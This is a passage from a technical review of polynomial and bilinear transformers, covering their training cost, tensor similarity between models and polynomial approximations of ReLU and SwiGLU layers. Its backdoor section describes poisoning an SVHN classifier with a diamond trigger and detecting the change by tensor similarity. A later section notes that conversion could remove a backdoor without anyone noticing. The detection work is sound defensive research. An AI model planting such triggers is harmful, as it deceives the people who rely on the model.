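The MLP's part of each term is a fixed tensor, but a still contains the softmax weights, so the strength of every path through a head changes with the text, even though the expansion is exact for every text. Predicting that strength from the weights also requires W_QK and the scores of all the other tokens. Sharkey carried out the expansion for one layer and left deeper models as "lengthy exercises for the reader". In a second layer, the outputs of the first layer's MLP also enter the attention scores, so the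 paths can no longer be separated into fixed MLP tensors and weights that depend only on the token embeddings.

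## The training cost of polynomial transformers, and comparing models by their weights

If every MLP layer is bilinear and attention uses no softmax, a transformer computes a polynomial of its input, and a fixed network of tensors describes the whole model. Few people would train such polynomial transformers if they learned much worse than ordinary ones. In the comparisons so far, models with bilinear MLP layers have learned almost as well as ordinary ones, but there is less evidence about attention without softmax. One benefit of polynomial transformers is that they can be compared by tensor similarity, which measures how closely two models agree without running either.

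### Bilinear MLP layers

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared eight kinds of MLP layer in models that fill in missing stretches of text. Gated layers have three matrices instead of two, so he reduced their hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameters and computation equal. These are the losses on held-out text for five of the layers:

| MLP layer | Loss |
|---|---|
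| ReLU | 1.677 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | 1.633 |

GEGLU is a gated layer whose σ is GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. The bilinear layer, which multiplies the outputs of two linear maps and has no activation function, gives about 70% of the improvement from ReLU to SwiGLU. In shorter training runs, the standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.003 to 0.010, so the bilinear layer's lead over ReLU is clear, but its deficit against ReGLU could be noise.

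The models had 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers with vectors of length 768. That makes about 200 million parameters before counting the vocabulary, so the 120 million in Sharkey's note is too low. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) found a similar advantage for gated layers at 223 million parameters, where SwiGLU reduced the final loss from 1.865 to 1.806.

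The much smaller TinyStories models of Pearce and colleagues ranked in the same order. After equal numbers of epochs, SwiGLU had the lowest loss, followed by ReGLU at 1.332 and then the bilinear model, which was only slightly behind SwiGLU. The SwiGLU model needed 6% fewer epochs to reach the bilinear model's final loss, but the two were level after equal training time.

Pearce and colleagues note that the equal-time result may change with kernel fusion, which combines several GPU operations into one. In a fused kernel, the activation function could add almost no time, and the bilinear layer would then lose its speed advantage. The 6% figure is the safer estimate, especially when training data is limited.

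### Bilinear attention

Bilinear attention replaces each softmax weight with the product of two scores. A head has two query-key matrices, W₁ and W₂, and adds

Σ_y (xᵀW₁y)(xᵀW₂y) W_OV y

to the residual stream at the current token x. Each term contains x twice and y three times, so the head computes a polynomial of degree five. A bilinear MLP layer doubles the degree, so one attention layer followed by one MLP layer has degree ten, and twelve such pairs have degree 10¹².

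With softmax, adding a third token changes the attention weights of the first two. In bilinear attention with W₁ = W₂, two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 have attention weights of 4 and 0, however many other tokens there are. Each attention weight depends only on the query and key tokens, so a fixed tensor can describe the head.

However, the attention weights no longer sum to one, so a head's output can grow with the length of the text. These weights can also be negative if W₁ and W₂ differ.

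In 2026, a researcher who later worked on tensor similarity trained four language models with about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, each combining SwiGLU or bilinear MLP layers with softmax or bilinear attention. He counted how many batches each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of MLP layer made almost no difference. The model with both bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention needed about 4% more batches than the one with SwiGLU MLPs and softmax attention.

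The 4% figure is uncertain. Bilinear attention needs twice as many query and key matrices, which gave those models about 10% more parameters. The researcher tried differential attention, which also has extra attention weights, as a fairer baseline, but it did so badly that he suspected a bug or poor settings.

The 4% is also measured in batches rather than time. Softmax attention had a fast, specialised GPU kernel and bilinear attention did not, so he compared them as if each training step took equally long. A good kernel for bilinear attention might make the step times equal, but its actual runs were slower.

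The tensor variants did much worse in earlier runs at about the size of GPT-2 Small. The researcher suspects this was because other people had tuned the training recipe for softmax models of that size, though the tensor variants may instead improve with scale. He estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. That range seems reasonable given one run per combination, and even the worst case would be acceptable for research models. These runs don't show how the gap would change in a model a hundred times larger.

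The models are also not quite polynomial, because they use RMSNorm, which divides each token's vector by a measure of its length before a layer processes it. The balance between the layer's output and the residual stream then depends on that length. The researcher thinks a tensor network can accommodate RMSNorm, but acknowledges that it can't accommodate the separate normalisation of queries and keys, which his models also used.

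### Attention in linear time

Bilinear attention has a potential speed advantage on long texts. Let q₁ and k₁ be the query and key for W₁, and q₂ and k₂ those for W₂. The product of the two scores is itself a single dot product of longer vectors:

(q₁·k₁)(q₂·k₂) = (q₁ ⊗ q₂)·(k₁ ⊗ k₂).

For example, take q₁ = (1, 2), k₁ = (3, 1), q₂ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (2, 4). The scores are 5 and 2, and their product is 10. The outer products q₁ ⊗ q₂ and k₁ ⊗ k₂, written as lists, are (1, 0, 2, 0) and (6, 12, 2, 4), and their dot product is also 10.

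The model can therefore process the keys before the query is available. For each token, it multiplies the long key by the token's value vector and adds the result to a running total. For a later token, it multiplies that token's long query by this total to get the weighted sum over all earlier tokens at once.

If h is the size of a head, this takes about h³ operations per token, however long the text is. The usual method compares each token with up to m earlier ones and takes about mh operations. The linear-time form is cheaper when m exceeds h². For h = 128, that means texts longer than 16,384 tokens. (The researcher's write-up gives 1,600, which is a slip.)

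The running total has 128³ entries per head, or about 2.1 million. Softmax attention stores 256 numbers per head for each earlier token, half for the key and half for the value, so it needs less memory than the running total for texts shorter than 8,192 tokens.

The linear-time form also shows that bilinear attention has a rank limit that softmax attention doesn't. Before the model masks out later tokens, the matrix of weights between all pairs of tokens has rank at most h², because the long queries and keys have h² entries. For h = 128, the limit only matters beyond 16,384 tokens, which is also where the linear-time form starts to save computation. If W₁ = W₂, the limit falls to 8,256, because the outer product of a vector with itself is symmetric.

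Higher-degree attention quickly becomes impractical this way. *Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention* (2026) notes that the long vectors have hᵖ entries for degree p. The BASED model uses degree two on compressed queries and keys, and adds a separate attention mechanism for nearby tokens.

### Larger and later polynomial models

The largest polynomial language model was built for homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data that it can't read, but common encryption schemes support only polynomial operations. In *PowerSoftmax*, Zimerman, Adir and colleagues (2024) trained the model, which has 1.4 billion parameters and 32 layers. Its attention raises each score to an even power p and divides by the sum, so with p = 2, scores of 2, 0 and 2 give weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

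Dividing by the sum isn't a polynomial operation, so the researchers first trained the model with the division in place. They then trained it further to keep the inputs to every non-polynomial step within a narrow range, and replaced those steps with polynomial approximations. They report reasoning and in-context learning abilities comparable to those of standard transformers of the same size.

This is good evidence that a language model with over a billion parameters can run on polynomials alone. It is weaker evidence for bilinear attention, because the division makes each token's weight depend on the other tokens again. The approximations also raise the polynomial's degree and hold only within the trained range, so the model is poorly suited to weight-based analysis. Zimerman and colleagues cite earlier reports that polynomial networks become unstable as they grow. The runs at 500 million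 parameters are too small to rule this out.

*Reading Why* (2026) compares variants of a small polynomial model and measures how well each one's decisions can be traced to single words. Replacing the model's bilinear MLP layers with GELU layers changed accuracy only slightly, from 78.98% to 77.1%. But the contributions attributed to individual words no longer added up exactly to the model's score, and their agreement with human annotators fell from 0.53 to 0.46. A softmax variant reached only 65.65%, but the paper cautions against judging softmax by this result because the variant lacked layer normalisation and a tuned learning rate.

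### Comparing two models by their tensors

Researchers often need to know whether two networks compute the same function, such as a model before and after further training. Comparing outputs on a dataset can miss differences on inputs outside it. Comparing weights directly can make equivalent networks look different, because very different weights can compute the same function. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues proposed tensor similarity in May 2026 to avoid both problems for polynomial models.

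In its simplest form, tensor similarity is the cosine between the two models' symmetrised tensors. We multiply matching entries, add the products and divide by the product of the two tensors' norms. The score lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose one layer computes 4x₁x₂ with a single hidden unit, whose row of L is (4, 0) and whose row of R is (0, 1). Another layer computes (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² with two hidden units. Their rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1) in both L and R, and their output weights are 1 and −1. The interaction matrices, before symmetrising, are

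- for the single hidden unit, rows (0, 4) and (0, 0)
- for the two hidden units, rows (0, 2) and (2, 0).

The cosine between these matrices is 8/(4 · √8), or about 0.71. Symmetrising turns the first matrix into the second, so the cosine becomes 1. This is the correct value because both layers compute 4x₁x₂.

Comparing the weights directly is not stable in this way. If we give the first layer an unused second hidden unit so that the shapes match, the cosine between the two R matrices is 0.5. Reversing the order of the second layer's hidden units changes the cosine to −0.5, although the function it computes stays the same.

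For single layers, the score is 1 exactly when one layer computes a positive multiple of what the other computes, so doubling every output doesn't change the score. In a classifier, the score can fall even when its decisions stay the same, for example if training adds the same polynomial to its outputs for all ten digits.

For deep models, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the Gram recursion from the χ-net section. It avoids building the full tensor, but it symmetrises only within each layer. A score of 1 therefore still proves that two models compute the same function, but a lower score doesn't prove that their functions differ. For example, the χ-net section's two ways of computing x₁²x₂² would score 0.

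### What Gaussian inputs add

The full version of the similarity measures how well the two models' outputs agree on random inputs whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is the average product of the two models' outputs, divided by the typical sizes of those outputs. For polynomials, this average has an exact formula in the weights, so no sampling is necessary.

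For two outputs with symmetric interaction matrices A and B, the average product is

2 tr(AB) + tr(A) tr(B),

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is twice the inner product from the simple version. The second term is new, and it can change the score. For x₁² and x₂², the simple cosine is 0 because the matrices have no nonzero entry in common. The Gaussian score is 1/3, because both outputs are always positive. Both versions give 1 for the two ways of computing 4x₁x₂.

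The printed derivation doesn't quite cover models with biases. It treats every input coordinate as Gaussian, but biases require an extra coordinate that is always 1. For example, the formula gives an agreement of 1/3 between the constant function 1 and x₁², while their actual agreement on Gaussian inputs is about 0.58. This doesn't affect the image experiments, because their models have no biases.

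### Tracking changes during training

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues saved models at many points during training and compared every pair. In the first experiment, they trained a classifier with one bilinear layer on the house-number digits of SVHN in nine stages. They started with the digits 0 to 4 and then added one digit at a time. After adding the 9, they continued training on all ten digits as a control, then removed the 9 and finally brought it back.

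Tensor similarity separated the stages with the 9 from those without it, while the cosine between the weights and a standard comparison of the outputs showed much weaker patterns. Comparing only the tensor slice for one output made the separation clearer. The slice for 9 was similar across all the stages without the 9, including the one after its removal, and almost orthogonal to the slice from the stages with it.

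A classifier that never sees a 9 learns to give that digit a low score on every image. After removal, the network may therefore be learning again that 9 is never the answer, so the change is probably not just forgetting.

The researchers also trained a second classifier from a different random start. They took its tensor after it had learned the digit 9 and subtracted its tensor from before. Comparing the first classifier with this difference gave nearly the same pattern. This is the experiment's best evidence that the method can find similarities between models despite differences in their weights, because two separately trained models are unlikely to order their hidden units the same way.

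The second experiment studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only later learns a rule that works on new ones. A bilinear layer learned to add two numbers modulo 113. Networks often solve this task with sines and cosines, which suit a layer that multiplies its inputs, because

cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)).

The saved models fell into three groups: the initial weights, the memorising network and the final solution. The tensor kept changing after accuracy on new examples had reached 100%, and settled only near the end of training, when the frequencies w also settled. From the accuracy curve alone, learning would have appeared to finish much earlier.

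The third experiment used a transformer with two layers of bilinear attention and no MLP layers, trained on about four billion tokens of The Pile, a large text collection. The model has only 2.9 million parameters, about three quarters of them in the embedding and unembedding. Tensor similarity showed several distinct periods across 101 saved models, while the other measures mainly separated the earliest ones from the rest. The researchers did not investigate what the model learned in each period.

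One of those other measures compared outputs on Gaussian inputs. In theory, it should closely match tensor similarity, but it apparently didn't show the later changes. The layer-by-layer symmetrisation could explain part of the difference. Sampling could too, because two layers of bilinear attention form a polynomial of degree 25, and a few extreme inputs can dominate its average. Until someone explains the mismatch, the periods in this model are hard to interpret.

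### Detecting a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger activates. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues added one to the SVHN classifier by training it further on data in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the upper-right corner and the label 9. The backdoor then worked on 96% of images with the diamond. Accuracy on clean test images was 81%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed it.

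The researchers summarised each comparison as Δ, the average similarity between models from the same period (before or after the backdoor) minus the average similarity between models from different periods. If those averages were 0.95 and 0.71, Δ would be 0.24.

| Measure | Δ |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine between weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, slice for 9 | 0.43 |
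| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Outputs on triggered images show the change most clearly, but a defender would have to know the trigger. Tensor similarity requires no images and still does better than the other measures that don't rely on the trigger. Comparing only the slice for 9 does even better. A defender wouldn't know in advance which class to examine, but could compute all ten slices and look for the largest change. The slice for 4 also changed, perhaps because a 4 resembles a 9.

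However, Δ is a poor way to compare measures because it doesn't account for how much each one ordinarily varies between models. A measure that always gave 1.00 within a period and 0.91 between periods would detect the backdoor perfectly with a Δ of only 0.09. The researchers also don't report Δ for the same amount of extra training on clean images, so part of the 0.24 may come from continued training. The forgetting experiment had such a control, and the backdoor test would be more convincing with one.

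The method also requires a trusted earlier version of the model. Someone who downloads only the backdoored model has nothing to compare it with.

### Are Gaussian inputs the right yardstick?

Like the tensor norm in the χ-net section, Gaussian inputs give every direction equal weight, including directions that never occur in real data. This is why tensor similarity can detect a backdoor. The diamond has almost no effect on agreement over clean images, but on Gaussian inputs the direction of its pixels counts as much as any other.

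The same property means that harmless differences affect the score. Suppose one model computes x₁² and another computes x₁² + 3x₂², where x₂ is a pixel that is always zero. The models agree on every real image, but their Gaussian score is only 0.58. The x₂ term matters to someone looking for hidden behaviour, but probably not to someone comparing what two models learned from the data.

The modular addition model is an extreme case. Its input has 226 entries, of which exactly two are 1, one for each number. Two different values of the same number never occur together, so almost half of the coefficients for pairs of inputs don't affect any real example, though they still count in the tensor. In that experiment, the frequencies are separate evidence that the network really was changing.

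Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how much the choice of input distribution matters. They trained small bilinear layers to find the second-highest of four numbers, using nine input distributions. For eight of them, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of outputs on that distribution. For the ninth, in which the last number was always −10, the correlation was 0.61. The last number was then almost never the correct answer, so many of the weights hardly mattered.

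They conclude that the measure is robust as long as all the weights contribute meaningfully. This condition often fails in practice, since many pixels in digit images are almost always dark and text uses only a tiny fraction of possible word combinations. The ninth distribution may therefore be the most realistic of the nine. Most of the small models also performed poorly on the task. A bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x, which limited accuracy to about 50% on distributions that are symmetric around zero.

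The assumed size of the inputs also matters, especially for high-degree models, and a single layer of bilinear attention already has degree five. For example, x and x + 0.1x⁵ differ by less than 1% when x is between −0.5 and 0.5, but their Gaussian score is only 0.68 because the fifth power dominates on larger inputs.

One could replace the standard Gaussian with a Gaussian whose variances and correlations match a dataset. The models x₁² and x₁² + 3x₂² would then score 1, since x₂ never varies in the dataset. But a direction that only a backdoor's trigger uses would also get little weight, so the measure would lose its main advantage over testing the model on clean data.

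### From detecting a change to explaining it

Tensor similarity can show that a model changed, and its slices can show which outputs changed, but it doesn't show which inputs or parts of the network are responsible. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate detection better than attribution, so their claim to have turned verifying explanations into "a solved algebraic problem" is too strong.

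A high score doesn't guarantee that a simplified model is faithful to the original. At a score of 0.99, the difference between the two tensors is still about 14% of the original's size, even after the best rescaling, because √(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.14. That difference could contain a rare but important behaviour.

It may be possible to explain the backdoor, since the classifier has one bilinear layer. One could subtract the interaction matrix for 9 before the attack from the one after it and decompose the result into eigenvectors. If the method works as it did on MNIST, one of the leading eigenvectors should show the diamond in the upper-right corner. The paper doesn't report this test, which would have connected a change in the score to a visible cause.

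In a transformer, the same subtraction gives the difference between two very large polynomials, and no comparable method makes that difference readable. The researcher who did the 500-million-parameter runs wrote in 2026 that he still could not interpret a polynomial transformer the size of GPT-2 Small.

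## Approximating ReLU and SwiGLU layers by polynomials

Most language models in use have MLP layers that no fixed tensor describes exactly, and few developers would retrain a model from scratch just to make its weights easier to decompose. Researchers have therefore tried to convert ordinary layers after training. One approach leaves the model unchanged and fits the closest polynomial to each layer, though the polynomial can be badly wrong on unusual inputs. Another continues training until the layer is bilinear, which may change how the model works.

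### One ReLU neuron by hand

The best polynomial approximation depends on the distribution of the inputs. Suppose a neuron's input z follows a standard normal distribution and its output is ReLU(z). The line with the smallest average squared error is then 0.399 + 0.5z. The constant is the neuron's average output, and the slope is the fraction of inputs for which the neuron is active.

The best quadratic is

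0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

The new term averages to zero and is uncorrelated with z, so adding it leaves the other two coefficients unchanged. The neuron's output has variance 0.341. The linear term explains 0.5² = 0.25 of this, or 73%. The quadratic term explains another 0.08, which brings the total to 97%.

| z | ReLU | Best line | Best quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −2.10 | 2.69 |
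| −2 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.90 | 7.69 |

Between −2 and 2, the quadratic is never off by more than 0.2. At −5 it gives about 2.7, while the true output is 0. A standard normal variable falls below −5 only about once in 3.5 million draws, so this error has almost no effect on the variance explained.

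Such inputs are less rare across a whole layer than in a single neuron. If 2,048 neurons each receive standard normal inputs, about one token in 850 produces at least one input above 5 or below −5. These inputs are more frequent if the real distribution has heavier tails than the normal one. Someone who wants to make the approximation fail can also search for them.

The 97% also assumes that the neuron is on half the time. A neuron that responds to something specific is usually off, and a parabola can't stay flat over most of its range and then rise. Shifting the mean of the input from 0 to −1 and −2 gives the following shares:

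| Neuron is on for | Variance explained by the line | Variance explained by the quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of inputs | 73% | 97% |
| 16% of inputs | 37% | 80% |
| 2.3% of inputs | 9% | 35% |

### From one neuron to a whole layer

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derived the best polynomial approximation to an entire trained layer. Their formulas need only the layer's weights and the mean and covariance of its inputs, which they assume to be Gaussian. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. Belrose and Rigg therefore hope that the fit will reflect the model more than the quirks of a dataset. The assumption also simplifies the mathematics, because a weighted sum of the Gaussian inputs is Gaussian, and so every neuron's input is Gaussian.

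Let the layer compute D ReLU(Wx + b). In linear regression, the slope is the covariance between output and input, divided by the covariance of the input. Stein's lemma gives the numerator. For Gaussian inputs, the covariance between a neuron's output and an input coordinate equals the covariance between the neuron's input and that coordinate, times the average slope of the activation function. ReLU has slope 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so its average slope is the probability p_h that neuron h is on. The covariance of the input then cancels, and the linear fit multiplies x by the matrix

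D diag(p) W.

The linear fit therefore replaces each of the on-off switches in Sharkey's account of a ReLU layer with its average.

Applying Stein's lemma a second time gives the quadratic part. For an output direction u, the interaction matrix is

Q = ½ Wᵀ diag(s ⊙ Dᵀu) W,

where s_h is the probability density of neuron h's input at zero, the point where ReLU bends. For the single neuron above, s is 0.399 and half of it is the coefficient 0.199. Apart from the factors s_h/2, this is the interaction matrix of a bilinear layer in which L and R both equal W. We can therefore split it into eigenvectors as in the digit classifier, and an extra row and column can hold the linear terms.

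Belrose and Rigg derive the quadratic approximation from a theorem that also covers higher degrees. They treat every product x_i x_j as an additional input and run an ordinary linear regression. This requires the average of a neuron's output times two input coordinates. They split each coordinate into a part that the neuron's input predicts linearly and a remainder that is independent of the neuron's input, which leaves only averages over a single variable. (The printed formula for two coordinates multiplies two terms that the derivation adds.) These single-variable averages have exact formulas for ReLU and GELU, and for other functions they can be computed by numerical integration. The theorem also applies to gated layers such as SwiGLU, but the published experiments don't include one.

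The regression takes a lot of computation. MNIST images have 784 pixels and therefore 307,720 products of two pixels, whose covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries. The formula for Q avoids this matrix when the input is a single Gaussian, but it does not hold for a mixture, and Belrose and Rigg modelled MNIST as a mixture of ten Gaussians, one per digit. They computed the quadratic for standard normal inputs and then adjusted it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. So only the linear fits in the experiments are in closed form, despite the paper's title. The quadratic fits should still be close to the best possible, because every local minimum in this kind of optimisation is a global minimum.

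### How the fit changes during training

The test network was an MLP with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained on MNIST. Belrose and Rigg saved it at many points during training and fitted a linear and a quadratic polynomial to each saved version. They expected the network to start out nearly linear and become more complicated, so the linear fit would get worse first and the quadratic fit later.

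The linear fit began to worsen sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps and kept worsening until about step 4,000, while the quadratic fit stayed almost as good throughout. Belrose and Rigg call this a quadratic phase, in which the network learns to use relationships between pairs of pixels. This pattern supports the first half of their prediction, but the results they describe don't show the quadratic fit declining later.

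Both fits also improved during the first few hundred steps. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that training first removes random noise from the initial weights. The improvement disappeared when they compared predicted class probabilities instead of raw outputs, so it may not reflect anything important about the network's decisions.

At the end of training, the quadratic fit explained more than 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Belrose and Rigg measured this on samples from the Gaussian mixture rather than real digits. They cite earlier work in which people found such samples hard to distinguish from real digits, so the difference between the samples and the real data may be small for MNIST. It could be much larger for a language model's activations, which a few Gaussians may describe poorly.

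The eigenvectors also changed during training. For the digit 3, recognisable shapes emerged from noise in both the linear coefficients and the top eigenvector of the quadratic part, though the eigenvector took longer to become clear. Belrose and Rigg found the images easiest to interpret between roughly steps 4,000 and 16,000. After that, the network overfitted and artefacts appeared in the eigenvector, much as they did in the unregularised bilinear classifiers. The method can therefore reveal a similar fault in a ReLU network that wasn't designed to be analysed this way.

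### Removing ten directions from the images

Belrose and Rigg also tested whether they could use the polynomial to break the original network. The linear fit has one coefficient for each pair of pixel and digit. A singular value decomposition of this 784 × 10 matrix gives ten directions in pixel space, ordered by how strongly they affect the scores. They removed the strongest of these directions from every test image and measured the accuracy again.

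The ReLU network's accuracy fell at almost the same rate as its approximations' accuracy. Removing four directions brought it below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it nearly to chance, although people could still read the digits. The linear fit has to fail when all ten are removed, because it then gives every image the same scores. The ReLU network could have relied on other information in the images, so its failure is good evidence that these directions matter to its predictions.

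Belrose and Rigg conclude that the approximation captures the network's behaviour outside its training distribution, which is more than their test shows. The test shows that the network depends on the information the linear fit uses, but not that the fit correctly predicts the network's outputs on strange inputs. The single neuron shows how wrong such predictions can be. A useful control would be to train a separate linear classifier on MNIST and remove its ten directions instead. If that did as much damage, the directions might reflect the digits more than this particular network.

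### What happens in a stack of layers

The formulas cover a network with one hidden layer. We could fit each layer of a deeper network separately and compose the polynomials, but their degrees would multiply, as in a χ-net. Composing ten quadratic fits gives a polynomial of degree 1,024.

Errors on large inputs can grow even faster. Suppose a number passes through four ReLU neurons in a row, each with a weight of one. An input of 5 stays at 5. If we replace each ReLU with the quadratic from above, the four outputs are 7.7, 15.8, 58 and 702. Fitting each quadratic to the inputs its neuron receives would reduce the error on typical numbers, but the error of any quadratic with a nonzero squared term still grows without limit as inputs get larger. A transformer normalises its vectors before each layer, which would limit the growth, but that step isn't a polynomial either.

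*NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes et al., 2021) converts deep networks into polynomials using Taylor expansions, which match a function and its derivatives at a single point. The cubic expansion of tanh around zero is z − z³/3. At z = 1 it gives 0.67 instead of 0.76, but at z = 3 it gives −6 instead of almost 1. ReLU has no such expansion around zero because it has no derivative there.

The method starts with the first layer and substitutes each layer's polynomials into the next. With four hidden layers and cubic expansions, the result has degree 3⁴ = 81. Morala and colleagues therefore discard all terms above a chosen total degree, usually two or three. To keep the expansions accurate, they also train with inputs scaled between −1 and 1 and force the absolute values of each hidden neuron's incoming weights to sum to one. With tanh, every hidden neuron's input then stays between −1 and 1.

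In a small simulation, the polynomial closely matched the restricted network but not the unrestricted one. The restricted network also learned more slowly. NN2Poly applies to any trained network with suitable activation functions, but its accuracy depends on a restriction that existing language models don't satisfy.

A larger test used Covertype, a dataset with 54 variables describing patches of forest, which the network had to sort into seven types. These are the results for the three degrees:

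| Maximum degree | Number of terms per forest type | Agreement with the network's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 99.3% |
| 2 | 1,540 | 99.3% |
| 3 | 29,260 | 95.3% |

Adding cubic terms made the approximation worse. For six of the seven forest types, the squared error was about ten to twelve times as high as with degree two. Morala and colleagues explain that a higher-order Taylor expansion can be accurate over a wider range, but its error grows faster outside that range. Adding cubic terms can't make a least-squares fit worse on the distribution it is fitted to, because setting their coefficients to zero gives back the quadratic fit.

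A linear function also reaches 99.3% agreement with the restricted network, so the network had apparently learned almost nothing nonlinear, and its own accuracy was only 72%. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether polynomials can represent a deep network that relies on its nonlinear layers.

### Expanding small language models

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used polynomial expansions on language models in 2022 but never published most of this work. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe how Greenblatt studied the way models with two to four layers predict whether the next word is "is" or "was". He chose this prediction because it accounts for a relatively large part of the models' loss, not because he expected it to be easy to explain.

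He rewrote each model as a sum of terms of increasing order. First-order terms give the effect of each earlier word alone, second-order terms add corrections for pairs of words, and so on. He found many small heuristics. For instance, one term could make a word count slightly more if it was capitalised, while another subtracted part of that effect. He saw no simple way to write them down, and no way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

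A later online comment attributes the failure to an exponential number of polynomial terms. The number does grow exponentially with the order. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs of words, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five. Greenblatt's own account is more cautious. He recalls that the expressions became unwieldy at around the fifth order, and that computing them might have been possible but was hard to do efficiently. He also doubts that such terms are the right level at which to understand a model, and faster computation would not resolve that doubt.

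Greenblatt says that Redwood also worked on "polynomial language models", although the same comment assumes that it studied only ordinary networks. He says that the method worked better on the polynomial models, which made some of the decompositions easier, and that he got moderately far with them. The mess he found therefore can't be only an effect of approximating ReLU or softmax. If his account is right, even an exact polynomial for a small language model can consist of many minor effects with no short summary. However, the evidence is a recollection of unpublished work, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt caution that the results may not fully transfer to larger models.

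### Training the gate away

Approximation errors disappear if the model itself becomes bilinear. A SwiGLU layer is bilinear when β = 0 in its Swish function, z · sigmoid(βz). Pearce and colleagues point out that one can therefore continue training an existing model while gradually lowering β to zero.

They tried this on TinyLlama-1.1B, a model pretrained on three trillion tokens. They lowered β to zero in equal steps over 120 million tokens of web text, then trained for another 280 million tokens with β at zero. A control model received the same training with β unchanged. The control matters because training on web text that differed from TinyLlama's original data would have affected the loss by itself.

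The bilinear model's loss ended about 0.05 above the control's. Assuming the loss is in nats, as is usual, the bilinear model gives the correct next token a probability about 5% lower on average. The gap was still shrinking when training stopped, and Pearce and colleagues, who tried just one schedule, expect a better one to reduce it. The conversion ran on a single GPU and used about 0.013% as many tokens as the original training. Each MLP layer in the converted model can now be written exactly as a tensor, but the model is not a polynomial transformer because its attention layers still use softmax.

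This is the most promising result for applying the methods to existing models, because the conversion takes little compute and leaves no approximation error in the MLP layers. But an exact description of the converted model helps us understand the original only if both work the same way. The experiment didn't test this, since it measured only their loss.

This is uncertain because lowering β to 0 changes the outputs of hidden units, and other weights have to change to compensate. If a unit's entry of Lx is −2, Swish gives −0.24 at the start, so the unit contributes little. At β = 0 it gives −1, the same magnitude as for an entry of +2. Some of the compensating changes may leave the mechanism intact, for example by moving computation between units, while others may replace it with a new one that predicts web text equally well.

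Average loss is also insensitive to rare behaviour. TinyLlama's original training data included code, but the text used for the conversion came from FineWeb, so the model might get worse at coding without anyone noticing. The conversion could also remove a backdoor unnoticed if its trigger never appears in the conversion data, because nothing in the training would preserve it. Someone who decomposed the converted model and found no backdoor could then wrongly conclude that the original had none.

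Researchers could test whether mechanisms survive conversion by removing the same attention heads or feature directions from the original and converted models and comparing the effects. They could also check whether a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model still describes the converted model's activations. A stricter conversion would train each bilinear layer to reproduce the original layer's outputs, including on unusual inputs, instead of training only on next-token prediction. Pearce and colleagues report none of these experiments.

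### Is SwiGLU close enough to bilinear?

Researchers may not need to convert ordinary gated layers to learn something general about them, if these layers resemble bilinear ones closely enough. The researcher who trained the 500-million-parameter polynomial models argued this in 2026, noting that SwiGLU, which open models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 use, differs from a bilinear layer only in the Swish function.

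He also listed properties that both kinds of layer share and ReLU layers lack. A ReLU layer's output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. A layer that multiplies two functions of its input has no such limit, because doubling the input can quadruple the output. A hidden unit in a gated layer can also add a positive or negative multiple of its output vector, while a ReLU neuron can add only positive multiples. The gated unit can therefore represent two opposite features that never occur together.

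Despite these similarities, SwiGLU units differ from bilinear units because Swish treats positive and negative inputs very differently. Let y be a unit's entry of Lx and z its entry of Rx. At y = 2 and z = 1, the SwiGLU unit outputs 1.76. If we reverse the sign of the whole input, it outputs 0.24, whereas a bilinear unit gives the same output in both cases. A SwiGLU unit can therefore nearly switch off for half of its inputs, which a bilinear unit can't do.

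The variance calculation for ReLU can be repeated here. Suppose y and z are independent standard normal variables. These are the shares of the variance of Swish(y) · z that the best polynomials explain:

| Approximation | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| A multiple of yz, as in a bilinear layer without biases | 70% |
| Best quadratic, which adds a multiple of z | 82% |
| Best cubic | 99.6% |

By this measure, a SwiGLU unit is further from a quadratic than the centred ReLU neuron, for which the figure was 97%. This is because Swish is nearly quadratic over the usual range, so multiplying it by z gives roughly a cubic. The figures improve if y is usually small, since Swish is almost linear near zero, and they would also change if y and z were correlated. One could compute them for every unit of a real language model from the covariance of its inputs, using Belrose and Rigg's formulas.

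A cubic fit would be much more accurate, but harder to interpret. For each output direction, its highest-degree part is a third-order tensor instead of an interaction matrix, so it can't be analyzed with the eigenvectors that made the digit classifier interpretable. It would require CP decompositions or similar methods, which have problems with uniqueness and computation.

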